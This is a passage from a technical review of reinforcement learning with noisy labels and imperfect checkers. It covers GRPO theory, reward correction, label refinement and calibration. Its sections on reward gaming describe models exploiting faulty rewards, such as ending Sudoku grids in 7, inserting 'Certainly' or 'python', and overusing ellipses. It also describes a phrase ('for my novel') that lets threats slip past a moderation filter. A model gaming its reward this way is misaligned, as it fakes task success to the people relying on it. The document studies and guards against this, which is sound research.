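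Smaller amounts of noise also reduced accuracy, by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by more as the noise increased. At 50% noise, Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO. Some change the limits on each update or discard groups of answers that all get the same reward, and one corrects for the noise rate. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct labels, and none was consistently better than ordinary GRPO trained on the same noisy data.

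Zhu and Kang's second experiment used real mistakes by human annotators. BIRD is a dataset of questions about databases, each paired with an SQL query that should retrieve the answer. They took 600 training examples and found that 372 needed correction. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. Correction raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points on a test set that had also been corrected. This is stronger evidence than the mathematics experiment for anyone training on human labels, though an error rate of 62% is far higher than most developers would face.

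### When noise only slows learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion from a mathematical model of GRPO. Let $\rho_0$ be the chance that the checker accepts an incorrect answer and $\rho_1$ the chance that it rejects a correct one. A correct answer then earns $1-\rho_1$ on average and an incorrect one earns $\rho_0$. The difference is

$$J=1-\rho_0-\rho_1.$$

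Let $b$ be the probability that the model answers a particular problem incorrectly. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, $\sigma(b)$, so the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of an incorrect one by $J/\sigma(b)$. For small updates and a learning rate of $\eta$, Rad and colleagues derive

$$\frac{db}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(b)}\,b^2(1-b)^2,\qquad \sigma(b)=\sqrt{q(1-q)},\qquad q=1-\rho_1-Jb,$$

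where $q$ is the share of answers that the checker accepts. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is above zero, errors decline towards zero however noisy the checker is. If $J$ is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, the model learns to answer incorrectly. In every case the model needs to produce both kinds of answer sometimes, since $b$ stays put at 0 or 1.

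Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as long when $J$ is 0.5. This is right for a model that is correct about half the time, but their equation gives longer delays as errors become rare. With $\rho_0=0.1$ and $\rho_1=0.2$ ($J=0.7$), reducing the error rate from 50% to 1% takes about 3.3 times as many updates as with a perfect checker, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 9 times as many. With a perfect checker, rewards vary less as errors disappear, so dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the few mistakes that remain. A checker that rejects a fifth of correct answers keeps the standard deviation large, which weakens this effect.

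The result also requires training without a penalty for moving away from the original model. With such a penalty, training settles at an error rate above zero that depends on $J$, so noise affects the final accuracy as well as the speed of training.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to write Python programs, using 10,239 training problems and 594 validation problems. They randomly changed the verdicts of the unit tests that checked each program. The table gives the share of validation problems solved at the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8%.

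| $J$ | Incorrect programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicts. The experiment did not establish that noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 updates. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about this. The collapse at $J=-0.1$ was much faster than expected from the equation for a value so close to zero. They think overlong programs, which automatically received no reward, may have lowered the actual $J$ further.

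The two rows with $J=0.3$ show that the type of error matters too. Rad and colleagues conclude that accepting incorrect programs does more harm than rejecting correct ones, and connect this with their formulas for late training. But those formulas predict the opposite, with faster progress when the checker never rejects a correct answer. The full equation fits the result because the model was wrong about 87% of the time at the start. At that stage, rewards vary less if the checker makes only false rejections, so each update is larger. For a model that is already right more than half the time, false rejections do more harm.

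### Redrawn errors and fixed errors

Rad and colleagues' theory and the losses Zhu and Kang measured can both be correct because they concern different kinds of error. In the Python experiment, a random draw determined whether the checker's verdict was changed each time it graded a program, whereas a wrong label in a dataset gives the same wrong verdict every time.

Zhu and Kang's training run sampled 16 answers to each problem in each of three passes through the data, so each problem was graded 48 times. If each grading had an independent 20% chance of error, about 38 of the 48 would be right and would outweigh the rest, and more training would help compensate for the errors. But a wrong stored label affects all 48 gradings, so more training only reinforces the wrong answer. Zhu and Kang therefore object to the experiment of Lv and colleagues, which flipped rewards at random even though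 ordinary checkers grade the same answer the same way each time.

For a classifier with two possible answers, a wrong label makes the checker accept the wrong answer and reject the right one every time, so both error rates are 1 and $J=1-1-1=-1$ for that message. According to the equation, the model will learn the wrong answer as fast as it would have learned the right one from a correct label.

Only learning from other messages can prevent this. Suppose that 100 messages are so similar that the model treats them alike, and 20 have wrong labels. The average $J$ is then $0.8-0.2=0.6$, and the group moves towards the right answer. This is the same tolerance to symmetric noise that the expected reward has in theory. The tolerance lasts until the model can recognise the 20 mislabelled messages individually, when each has its own $J$ of −1. However, if annotators mislabelled most of the harmless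 messages in one dialect, the average $J$ for that dialect is negative from the beginning, and learning from similar messages makes the error worse.

Mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, and a wrong label rewards only one of them. If a fraction $m$ of the model's incorrect answers match the wrong label, then $\rho_0=m$ and $\rho_1=1$, so $J=-m$. Zhu and Kang took their wrong labels from the model they trained, so it reproduced them easily. Its average reward was about 2.5 times as high on the wrong labels as on correct ones. The equation implies that training should have lowered the model's accuracy, but its single-attempt accuracy did not fall, probably because the equation leaves out what the model learned about formatting.

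Zhu and Kang also used random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 as labels. A model's answers would rarely match these, so $J$ should be close to zero, yet accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. One likely reason is that GRPO gives a very large advantage to the only matching answer in a group, so a chance match can strongly reinforce a wrong answer.

### Correcting the rewards

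Cai and colleagues propose to undo the checker's errors in the reward itself, much as loss correction does in supervised fine-tuning. They replace the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}.$$

With $\rho_0=0.1$ and $\rho_1=0.2$, a reward of 1 becomes 1.286 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.143. A correct answer receives 1.286 80% of the time and −0.143 otherwise, so its average reward is 1. An incorrect answer receives 1.286 only 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0. The corrected rewards therefore equal the true ones on average, as long as the errors do not depend on the problem or on the content of the answer.

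Their second method needs only $\rho_1$. It multiplies the update for each accepted answer by $\rho_1$ and for each rejected answer by $\rho_1-1$, here 0.2 and −0.8. Correct answers then get an average weight of 0 and incorrect ones −0.7, so on average the update points in the same direction as with true rewards. Cai and colleagues call this forward correction and the first method backward correction.

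Ordinary GRPO cancels backward correction completely, just as it cancels class weights, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any rescaling or constant shift. This step also cancels forward correction if the correction's weights pass through it. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly, scaled by a constant.

The correction also cannot change which policy is best. It shifts and rescales the reward equally for every problem, and when $J$ is above zero, the noisy reward is already higher on average for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Any benefit must come from changes in the size and variability of the updates, or in their balance with other terms such as the penalty for policy drift.

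Cai and colleagues nevertheless report sizeable improvements. One experiment used the natural errors of a rule-based checker, which often rejects correct mathematics answers because of their format. During training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck a tenth of the rejected answers, and estimated $\rho_1$ from the rejections it overturned. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

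| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Second opinions only | Second opinions and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Correction improved scores by between 1.4 and 2.4 points over the uncorrected checker. The gain was larger in an experiment with artificial errors on the smallest Qwen model. The checker accepted 20% of incorrect answers, and it rejected 5% or 45% of correct ones depending on their format. Uncorrected training scored 17.6%, backward correction 31.2% and forward correction 31.9%.

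By the theory of Rad and colleagues, the uncorrected model should have improved, if slowly, because $J$ was 0.75 for some formats and 0.35 for others. Instead it finished below its starting accuracy of 20.3%, so something else probably went wrong in that run. The corrected versions may have avoided the problem for reasons unrelated to the noise rates. They also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so a run that left out this division but made no correction would show how much of the gain comes from the correction.

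Zhu and Kang found no such benefit. They gave forward correction the true noise rate of their mathematics data, and at 50% noise it did no better than plain GRPO. On the database queries, models trained with forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected data, and one of them did clearly worse than with plain GRPO.

Errors that are fixed for each problem are a sufficient explanation. In the mathematics data, half of the problems had correct labels, and the other half rewarded the wrong answer every time. The overall error rate of 50% does not show which half a problem belongs to, and a single formula cannot reverse the rewards for one half without reversing them for the other. With the artificial errors of Cai and colleagues, even those that depended on format, each differently worded solution to the same problem was judged afresh, so a correct solution could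 still earn a reward if the model worded it another way.

The disagreement could also come from how Zhu and Kang implemented the correction. They list the standard GRPO advantage among the settings that all their mathematics runs shared, including the one with forward correction. If their code corrected the rewards before computing that advantage, the correction would have cancelled out and the run would have been ordinary GRPO.

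### Replacing labels during training

If a constant correction can't repair fixed errors, the alternative is to find the wrong labels individually. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (April 2026), Yang, Zhu and colleagues proposed a way to do this during reward training. They call a wrong label active if the model sometimes produces it as an answer, and inactive if the model never does. An inactive label gives every sampled answer a reward of zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. An active label rewards a particular wrong answer. In the earlier formula, $J$ is zero for an inactive label and negative for an active one.

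Yang and colleagues also noticed that accuracy at first rises about equally on correctly and incorrectly labelled problems. The rewards from correctly labelled problems improve the model's general method, which helps it solve the mislabelled ones too. Accuracy on the mislabelled problems falls behind only later. Early stopping in supervised fine-tuning relies on the same pattern.

Their analysis gives a noise level below which correct answers should continue to gain on wrong labels:

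$$\rho_c=\frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c+G_n}.$$

Here $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and incorrectly labelled problems, and $\gamma$ measures how much an update on a correctly labelled problem helps with an incorrectly labelled one. If $G_c$ and $G_n$ are equal and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the limit is one third. When the problems are less similar, $\gamma$ is smaller and the limit is lower. The analysis also assumes that the model initially gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong label.

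The remedy, online label refinement, uses the early period in which the model improves on both kinds of problem. In each pass through the data, the algorithm records the model's most common answer to every problem and the share of samples that gave it. After about five passes, it replaces the stored label with this answer if the share has been rising by more than a set amount per pass and the answer was the most common one in more of the earlier passes than any other.

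Yang and colleagues tested this on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, using 800 mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, which was 24.8% before training.

| Wrong labels | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, refined | Active, GRPO | Active, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
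| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Refinement helped in every row, but its score with active labels was higher at 50% noise than at 30%, which suggests that differences of a few points may be due to chance. The method worked because the replacements were accurate. At 50% active noise, more than 90% of the labels it chose were correct. Keeping only the examples with the smallest loss, a common way to avoid noisy labels in supervised training, reduced accuracy from 35.5% to 18.1%. In GRPO, a small loss often means that all the answers in a group earned the same reward, so there was nothing to learn.

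TTRL, which ignores the labels and rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer, scored 36.9%, slightly higher than GRPO with half of the labels wrong. Labels this noisy gave no improvement over training on the model's own majority answers until refinement removed many of the errors.

Yang and colleagues chose the active labels during training from the wrong answers the model was giving at the time, so the wrong label for a problem could change. An annotator's mistake stays the same once it is stored, which gives the model longer to learn it but also allows the model to move away from it.

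Refinement is riskier for a yes-or-no classifier with a rare class. Suppose a threat in unfamiliar slang is correctly labelled "unsafe", but in five successive passes the model calls it "safe" in 6, 6, 7, 8 and 8 of eight samples. The share of "safe" answers rises by 0.075 per pass, above the 0.05 threshold that worked best for Yang and colleagues, and "safe" is the majority answer in every pass. The algorithm would replace a correct label with a wrong one, on the kind of message the filter most needs to learn. A developer could have people review the proposed changes to "unsafe" labels. There would be few to review if the class is rare.

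### The missing supervised comparison

These results don show whether reward training is more robust to wrong labels than supervised fine-tuning, because they compare reward training on noisy labels only with other reward training. Correcting the database queries, for example, raised accuracy by up to 12.1 points in reward training. Reward training would be the more robust method if supervised fine-tuning on the same 600 examples gained more than that from the correction, say 20 points rather than 3.

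A matched experiment would train both methods from the same starting model, using the same correct labels in one run and the same noisy labels in another, then compare how much accuracy each method loses on a clean test set. This is hard to do in mathematics because the label is usually just the final answer, and supervised fine-tuning also needs a worked solution to imitate. If the solutions come from another source, the two methods no longer learn from the same information. A classifier that answers in one word avoids this problem because its label is the complete answer under either method.

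## Reward gaming when the labels are wrong

Three separate faults can raise a model's measured reward without making it better at the task. The model can fit a wrong label by learning the incorrect answer recorded for one message. If annotators make the same mistake on every example with a certain feature, the model can exploit that labelling pattern by learning to respond to the feature. If the reward comes from a trained network, the policy can exploit this reward model by finding outputs that differ from its training data and receive too high a score.

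With fixed labels and two possible answers, a model can fit wrong labels and exploit patterns in them. But those patterns are in the users' messages, which the model doesn't control. The dataset fixes the reward for each answer, so the closest the model can come to gaming the reward is to always answer "safe". If the reward depends on free text that the model writes, the model can produce the rewarded feature on every input. Exploiting a reward model is possible only when the reward is learned, and in practice the model also needs enough freedom in its output to find the reward model's weak points.

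In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) find that whether a policy can learn to trigger the errors matters more than the error rate. Wrong acceptances that a policy could learn to trigger led to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that it could not trigger reduced accuracy gradually or did limited harm.

### A Sudoku generator that learned to write 7

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) was an early demonstration that very few wrong labels can lead to reward gaming. It turned Sudoku into a writing task in which the model receives the first 36 to 80 numbers of a 9-by-9 grid and has to write the rest so that no row, column or 3-by-3 block repeats a number.

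The reward was a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished grid was valid. Its dataset held 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. Of those labelled valid, 500 were actually invalid, which is 0.05% of the dataset. These 500 were the only grids that ended in 7, to imitate annotators who misjudge every example of one rare kind.

The classifier was 99.3% accurate on held-out grids, but it accepted all 1,000 of the complete, invalid grids ending in 7 that Pang and colleagues gave it. The held-out test could hardly have revealed this, because only about 25 of its 50,000 grids would have ended in 7, and their labels were wrong in the same way, so accepting them counted as correct.

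A generator trained with ordinary supervised learning on the 500,000 "valid" grids completed 74.7% of its grids correctly, despite the 500 bad examples. Reward training, which also started from a supervised model, raised the average reward above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of the resulting outputs were valid. About 85% of them ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of the reference solutions.

The experiment's conditions favoured gaming. Pang and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty for drifting from the supervised model that gave the highest reward, and the generator had only 43,000 parameters. The experiment shows that a few systematic errors can ruin reward training, but not how often they do.

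### How training amplifies a rare error

Let $q$ be the share of outputs that end in 7, and suppose that a single score in the model controls this ending. Supervised training moves the score in proportion to $f-q$, where $f$ is the share of the training examples that end in 7. It stops when $q$ reaches $f$, which is 0.1% here. Reward training moves the score in proportion to $q(1-q)$ times the difference in average reward, which gives

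$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\eta\,q^2(1-q)^2\,(R_7-R_{\text{other}}),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. While outputs ending in 7 earn more than the others, $q$ keeps rising towards 1. Growth is slow at first, because only about one output in 1,000 has the ending, and speeds up as the ending becomes more common.

A correct solution gets the same reward as a false 7, so a generator that could solve every grid would gain nothing from falsely ending in 7. This generator could solve about three-quarters of the grids, but a final 7 got a high reward on any grid. Once nearly every output ended in 7, getting the other numbers right no longer increased the reward.

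Reward training works as a search for the reward's mistakes. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) formalises this claim. Under certain assumptions, maximising reward produces examples that are hard for the current reward model, and a developer can use these examples to improve it.

### Gaming when every label is correct

Pang and colleagues also produced reward gaming without any wrong labels. In a second Sudoku dataset, 99.9% of the invalid grids happened to have a repeated number among their last nine. A classifier could do very well by checking only for this repeat, and theirs reached 99.9% accuracy on held-out grids. Early in reward training, the generator wrote about 133,000 outputs without such a repeat. Of these, 92.8% were invalid, and the invalid ones still earned an average reward of 0.983.

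The same thing happened in translation from Chinese to English. A network trained on experts' error annotations assigned a reward to each word in a translation. The experts had treated 98.3% of ellipses as error-free, and after reward training more than three-quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis. BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, never rose above 21.0, compared with 23.1 for the supervised model. In another run the model favoured the word "conduct" and wrote that countries had been able to "conduct the evidence" about a virus.

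The last cause they identify is a shift in the data, when the policy starts to produce kinds of output that were not in the reward model's training data. In a third Sudoku dataset, every grid ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in other numbers. Reward rose above 0.8 while fewer than 10% of the outputs were valid. A summariser failed in a similar way. Its reward model scored how faithful a summary was to the source articles, but had been trained only on summaries of at least seven tokens. After the summariser's training, over 90% of its summaries were at most two tokens long.

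The usual protection against reward gaming is a penalty for drifting from the supervised model, but it did not always work. When Pang and colleagues used BLEURT, a learned measure of quality, to reward translations, long translations became more repetitive even under a strong penalty. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes how a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes during training.

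### Which errors a policy exploits

Later work showed that a policy can game a reward that is not learned, and that it does not exploit many of the errors it could. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) took an exact checker for sums of decimal numbers and added one kind of error at a time. The table shows test accuracy after training with a variant of GRPO.

| Checker's errors | Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | OLMo3 (7 billion) |
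|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
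| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic acceptances clearly did more damage than random errors or systematic rejections. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the latter two mostly delay learning, but this understates the harm from random rejections, which left OLMo3 13.5 points below the clean run. With systematic acceptances, models that learned to begin answers with "Certainly" still reasoned properly, but stopped improving because every answer earned the reward. Models that learned to begin with "python" wrote code-like text and made up its output.

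Two measurements taken before training help to explain the difference. One is how often the model already writes the phrase. The other is what Egashira and colleagues call conditional advantage,

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}A_i^*,$$

where $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain phrase $t$ and $A_i^*$ is an output's advantage under the exact checker. It is negative if outputs with the phrase are usually worse than others. Frequent phrases with a negative value tended to cause collapse, while phrases with a positive value tended to cause a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative value usually died out. "Reason step by" had a value of −0.13 and appeared in 12.8% of outputs, and rewarding it cut the true reward to 0.02. "Let me verify" had almost the same value (−0.14) but appeared in 5.9%, and the final reward was 0.89. These are single training runs, so the exact boundary is uncertain.

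The Sudoku ending seems to contradict this, since it was both rare and nearly always wrong. The false 7 probably kept its advantage over honest attempts because the tiny generator could not learn to solve the grids reliably. The arithmetic models improved quickly, so a rare trick offered little advantage.

A low initial error rate is therefore only weak evidence that training will go well. OLMo3 ended up worse when the checker accepted only near misses that were too high, or only those that were too low, than when it accepted both, even though the one-sided checkers made fewer errors.

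### A mislabelled phrase in moderation data

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 messages in the running example contain the phrase "for my novel", and 80 of these are unsafe. The annotators take the phrase as a sign of fiction and label all 200 "safe". They label everything else correctly, including the other 420 unsafe messages, so only 0.8% of the labels are wrong.

| | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on correct labels | Unsafe messages caught |
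|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 99.2% | 100% | 500 of 500 |
| Classifier that calls every message with the phrase safe | 100% | 99.2% | 420 of 500 |

A model learns this shortcut in supervised fine-tuning. None of the 200 messages containing "for my novel" has the label "unsafe", so the cross-entropy loss on them is lowest when the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0. In offline reward optimisation, never answering "unsafe" on these messages also earns the highest expected reward. The model cannot add the phrase to a message, but any user can get a threat past the filter by writing "for my novel" after it.

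Reward training changes how quickly the model learns the shortcut and how certain it becomes. If the model initially recognises the 80 messages as unsafe, it gives the label "safe" a low probability, so the reward pushes it towards that label as weakly as it did towards the slang threat's label. A developer who stops early therefore has a better chance of avoiding the shortcut with reward training.

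If training continues, reward optimisation can do worse than supervised fine-tuning. Suppose the annotators had labelled only 60 of the 80 messages "safe", and that the model can tell all 80 from the harmless ones. A lower cutoff would still catch them after supervised fine-tuning, but it would not under the highest-reward policy, as shown earlier. With two possible answers, reward optimisation makes the model certain of the more common label, but it does not spread the error to messages without the phrase.

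Experiments with planted shortcuts also show no general advantage for either approach. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, trained Llama models with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO, another method that learns from good and bad answers. In 10% or 90% of the training examples, the good answers shared an irrelevant feature, such as a date, or came from an unusually narrow range. Supervised fine-tuning did worse on mathematics but better on most questions about documents, where it often scored 40–48% against 30–34% for the other two. DPO and KTO also learned from rejected answers, which supervised fine-tuning did not see, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective. None of the methods sampled new answers during training.

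The risk is greater when the filter writes out its reasoning and a second model grades it, as in the moderation study where explanations got shorter under a simpler reward. If the grader approves any reasoning that contains "clearly fictional", the filter can write those words about every message. An error in grading a few explanations could then spread to all of them, as the final 7 did.

### Refreshing an exploited reward

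Relabelling 200 messages fixes the mislabelled phrase. A learned reward needs repeated correction, because each round of training leads the policy to new outputs. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates updates to the reward model and the policy, and reports that earlier methods that used continuing feedback got much worse after some number of batches. Both remedies require new judgements, so neither is strictly offline.

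Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much expert feedback such corrections need. They trained a policy against a proxy reward until it over-optimised the proxy, meaning the expert's score fell while the proxy's rose. They then collected the expert's written assessments of the latest outputs, updated the proxy and continued training. The policies were Qwen3-8B, which wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote plans for AI safety experiments. They built each proxy from the same model as its policy, and a stronger Claude model served as the expert.

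Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the plans. The table shows the share of that gain achieved by each method that used fewer expert assessments, with the reduction in assessments in brackets.

| Treatment of the proxy | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 8% | 39% |
| New written grading criteria | up to 35% (50 times fewer) | about 35% (30 times fewer) |
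| Fine-tuning on fewer assessments | about 80% (up to 20 times fewer) | 100% (10 times fewer) |
| Fine-tuning on more assessments | 100% (3 times fewer) | 100% |

The expert's written reasons mattered, since a proxy trained only on the numerical scores was over-optimised within 200 steps of every update, even with as many examples as the largest fine-tuning run on stories. The choice of outputs for the expert to assess also mattered. When Ye and Benton retrained the story writer from the beginning, proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gain, but the proxy trained only on the original model's stories did not. This fits Pang and colleagues' account of shifting data.

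The study covers two tasks with one or two runs per method. It also measures success with the same expert model that supplies the feedback, so it cannot show whether the policies learned to exploit that model's weaknesses.

Occasional access to a correct reward may prevent collapse without removing the behaviour that the faulty reward taught. In the arithmetic experiments, using the exact checker at every tenth step meant that most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required the checker at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept writing the rewarded phrase and learned to combine it with correct answers.

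### Checks for gaming

Plotting the reward beside accuracy on a clean test set throughout training is the most direct check. If reward rises while clean accuracy falls or stalls, the model is probably gaming the reward. Zhu and Kang's model earned more reward on wrong labels while becoming less accurate than with correct ones. A suspiciously high score on held-out recorded labels is another sign, as it was with RVL-CDIP. In the phrase example, that means a score clearly above 99.2%. But a difference of 0.8 points is easy to miss, and the reward and accuracy curves may never diverge if the model learned the shortcut in an earlier supervised stage.

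If the reward is a learned model or an imperfect checker, the developer should also test it on the policy's own outputs. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring, at the start and end of training, how often it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects outputs. For the Sudoku generator, checking 100 outputs would have been enough to reveal the classifier's errors, despite its 99.3% test accuracy. For stories or explanations, this test requires a judge whose errors the policy has not learned to exploit.

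Measuring accuracy by subgroup reveals errors that an average hides. In the phrase example, overall recall is 84%, but recall on messages with the phrase is zero. A random clean sample of 1,000 messages would contain only about eight unsafe ones with the phrase, so the developer would need to sample such messages separately, and would have to suspect the phrase before doing so.

Removing the suspected feature tests whether the model relies on it. If deleting "for my novel" changes many answers from "safe" to "unsafe", and adding it to known threats has the opposite effect, the model is relying on the phrase. For free text, a developer can rephrase the outputs and score them again. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 43% of the reward gained against one reward model disappeared after rephrasing. These tests can mislead if the phrase changes what a message means. They can also miss a model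 that relies on related wording, such as "in my story". If the reward has changed the model's whole approach, as happened with "python", deleting the word from an output will not fix the answer.

A stopping rule limits the damage by halting training when a check fails. In their experiments with written grading criteria, Ye and Benton collected 100 expert scores after every 50 training steps, and stopped to update the proxy if the average had fallen by more than one standard deviation. They checked frequently because over-optimisation proved hard to reverse. The rule can miss a slow decline over many intervals, and it catches a collapse between two checks too late. It also misses a plateau like the one with "Certainly", where true performance stops improving but never falls.

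## Calibration after supervised and reward training

A model can lose calibration without exploiting flaws in its reward or becoming less accurate. This matters to developers who block messages above a chosen probability or send uncertain ones to human reviewers. If a model gives nearly every answer, right or wrong, a probability close to 1, that probability is of little use for either purpose.

### Measuring calibration

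Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. The developer sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence and computes

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in each bin. The Brier score is the average of $(c-a)^2$, where $c$ is the confidence in an answer and $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both.

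Suppose a model gives 50 answers with a confidence of 0.99, of which 45 are right, and 50 with a confidence of 0.60, of which 30 are right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.045, and its Brier score is 0.169. If it gave all 100 answers a confidence of 0.75, which is its overall accuracy, the ECE would fall to 0 but the Brier score would rise to 0.188. The constant confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't show which answers to check. ECE should therefore be reported with a score that rewards separating right answers from wrong ones, such as the Brier score or AUROC.

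ECE can also be low despite large errors in a rare class. Suppose a filter gives 200 of 10,000 messages a 0.9 probability of being unsafe, but only 100 of them are, and all its other probabilities are accurate. The ECE is 0.008, although the probability is 40 percentage points too high for the messages the filter is most likely to block. A developer should check those messages separately.

### Proper scoring rules and the match reward

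A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best average score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) lists log loss and the Brier score as examples. The table compares these two rules with a reward of 1 for matching the label, for a kind of message labelled "unsafe" 70% of the time.

| Probability given to "unsafe" | Log loss | Brier score | Match reward |
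|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.70 |

If 70% of examples with the same input are labelled positive, log loss and the Brier score are best when the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7, while the expected reward for matching the recorded label keeps rising as that probability approaches 1. Supervised fine-tuning minimises log loss, so in theory it gives calibrated probabilities for the recorded labels, but label noise shifts these away from the probabilities of the true labels. In practice, memorising the recorded labels makes a model overconfident, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports that calibration can get worse even as classification error falls.

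An entropy bonus stops a reward-trained policy from becoming completely certain. Let $q$ be the true probability that an answer is right, $p$ the probability that the policy gives to it, and $\gamma$ the weight of the bonus. With two possible answers, the objective is

$$qp+(1-q)(1-p)+\gamma\big[-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)\big],$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{2q-1}{\gamma}.$$

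For $q=0.7$, a bonus weight of 0.1 gives $p=0.98$, while a weight of 0.472 gives the correct value of 0.70. But a weight of 0.472 gives only $p=0.84$ for $q=0.9$, and at most 0.89 for any $q$. The correct weight is about 0.36 for $q=0.9$ and 0.21 for $q=0.99$, so no single weight calibrates every case. A penalty for drifting from a reference model has a similar effect, but it pulls $p$ towards the reference model's probability, whereas the bonus pulls $p$ towards 0.5.

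A developer who knows $\gamma$ could in principle solve the formula for $q$, but only if training reached the optimum precisely, which is unrealistic when the bonus is small. At $\gamma=0.01$, the best $p$ for $q=0.7$ is about $4\times10^{-18}$ below 1. The policy would practically never sample the other answer, so training could not settle on that value.

### Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO on decision tasks

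Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared the two kinds of training on multiple-choice questions and content moderation. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on either 500 questions from CommonsenseQA (five options per question) or 500 prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset, which the model had to classify as safe or unsafe. They also tested the models on two datasets not used in training, OpenBookQA (four options per question) and XSTest, which checks for exaggerated caution. They took the probability of the final answer token as the model's confidence.

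The table averages the results over the three model sizes. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE, both in per cent.

| Test set | Before training | Supervised | GRPO | GRPO with calibration loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 75.0 / 22.6 | 76.3 / 7.4 | 79.8 / 18.7 | 78.4 / 13.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.3 / 12.3 | 86.9 / 4.6 | 91.1 / 7.7 | 92.5 / 3.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 79.4 / 19.3 | 86.5 / 4.2 | 88.5 / 11.3 | 88.9 / 7.6 |
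| XSTest | 79.8 / 18.9 | 83.0 / 9.0 | 84.6 / 15.3 | 85.4 / 10.3 |

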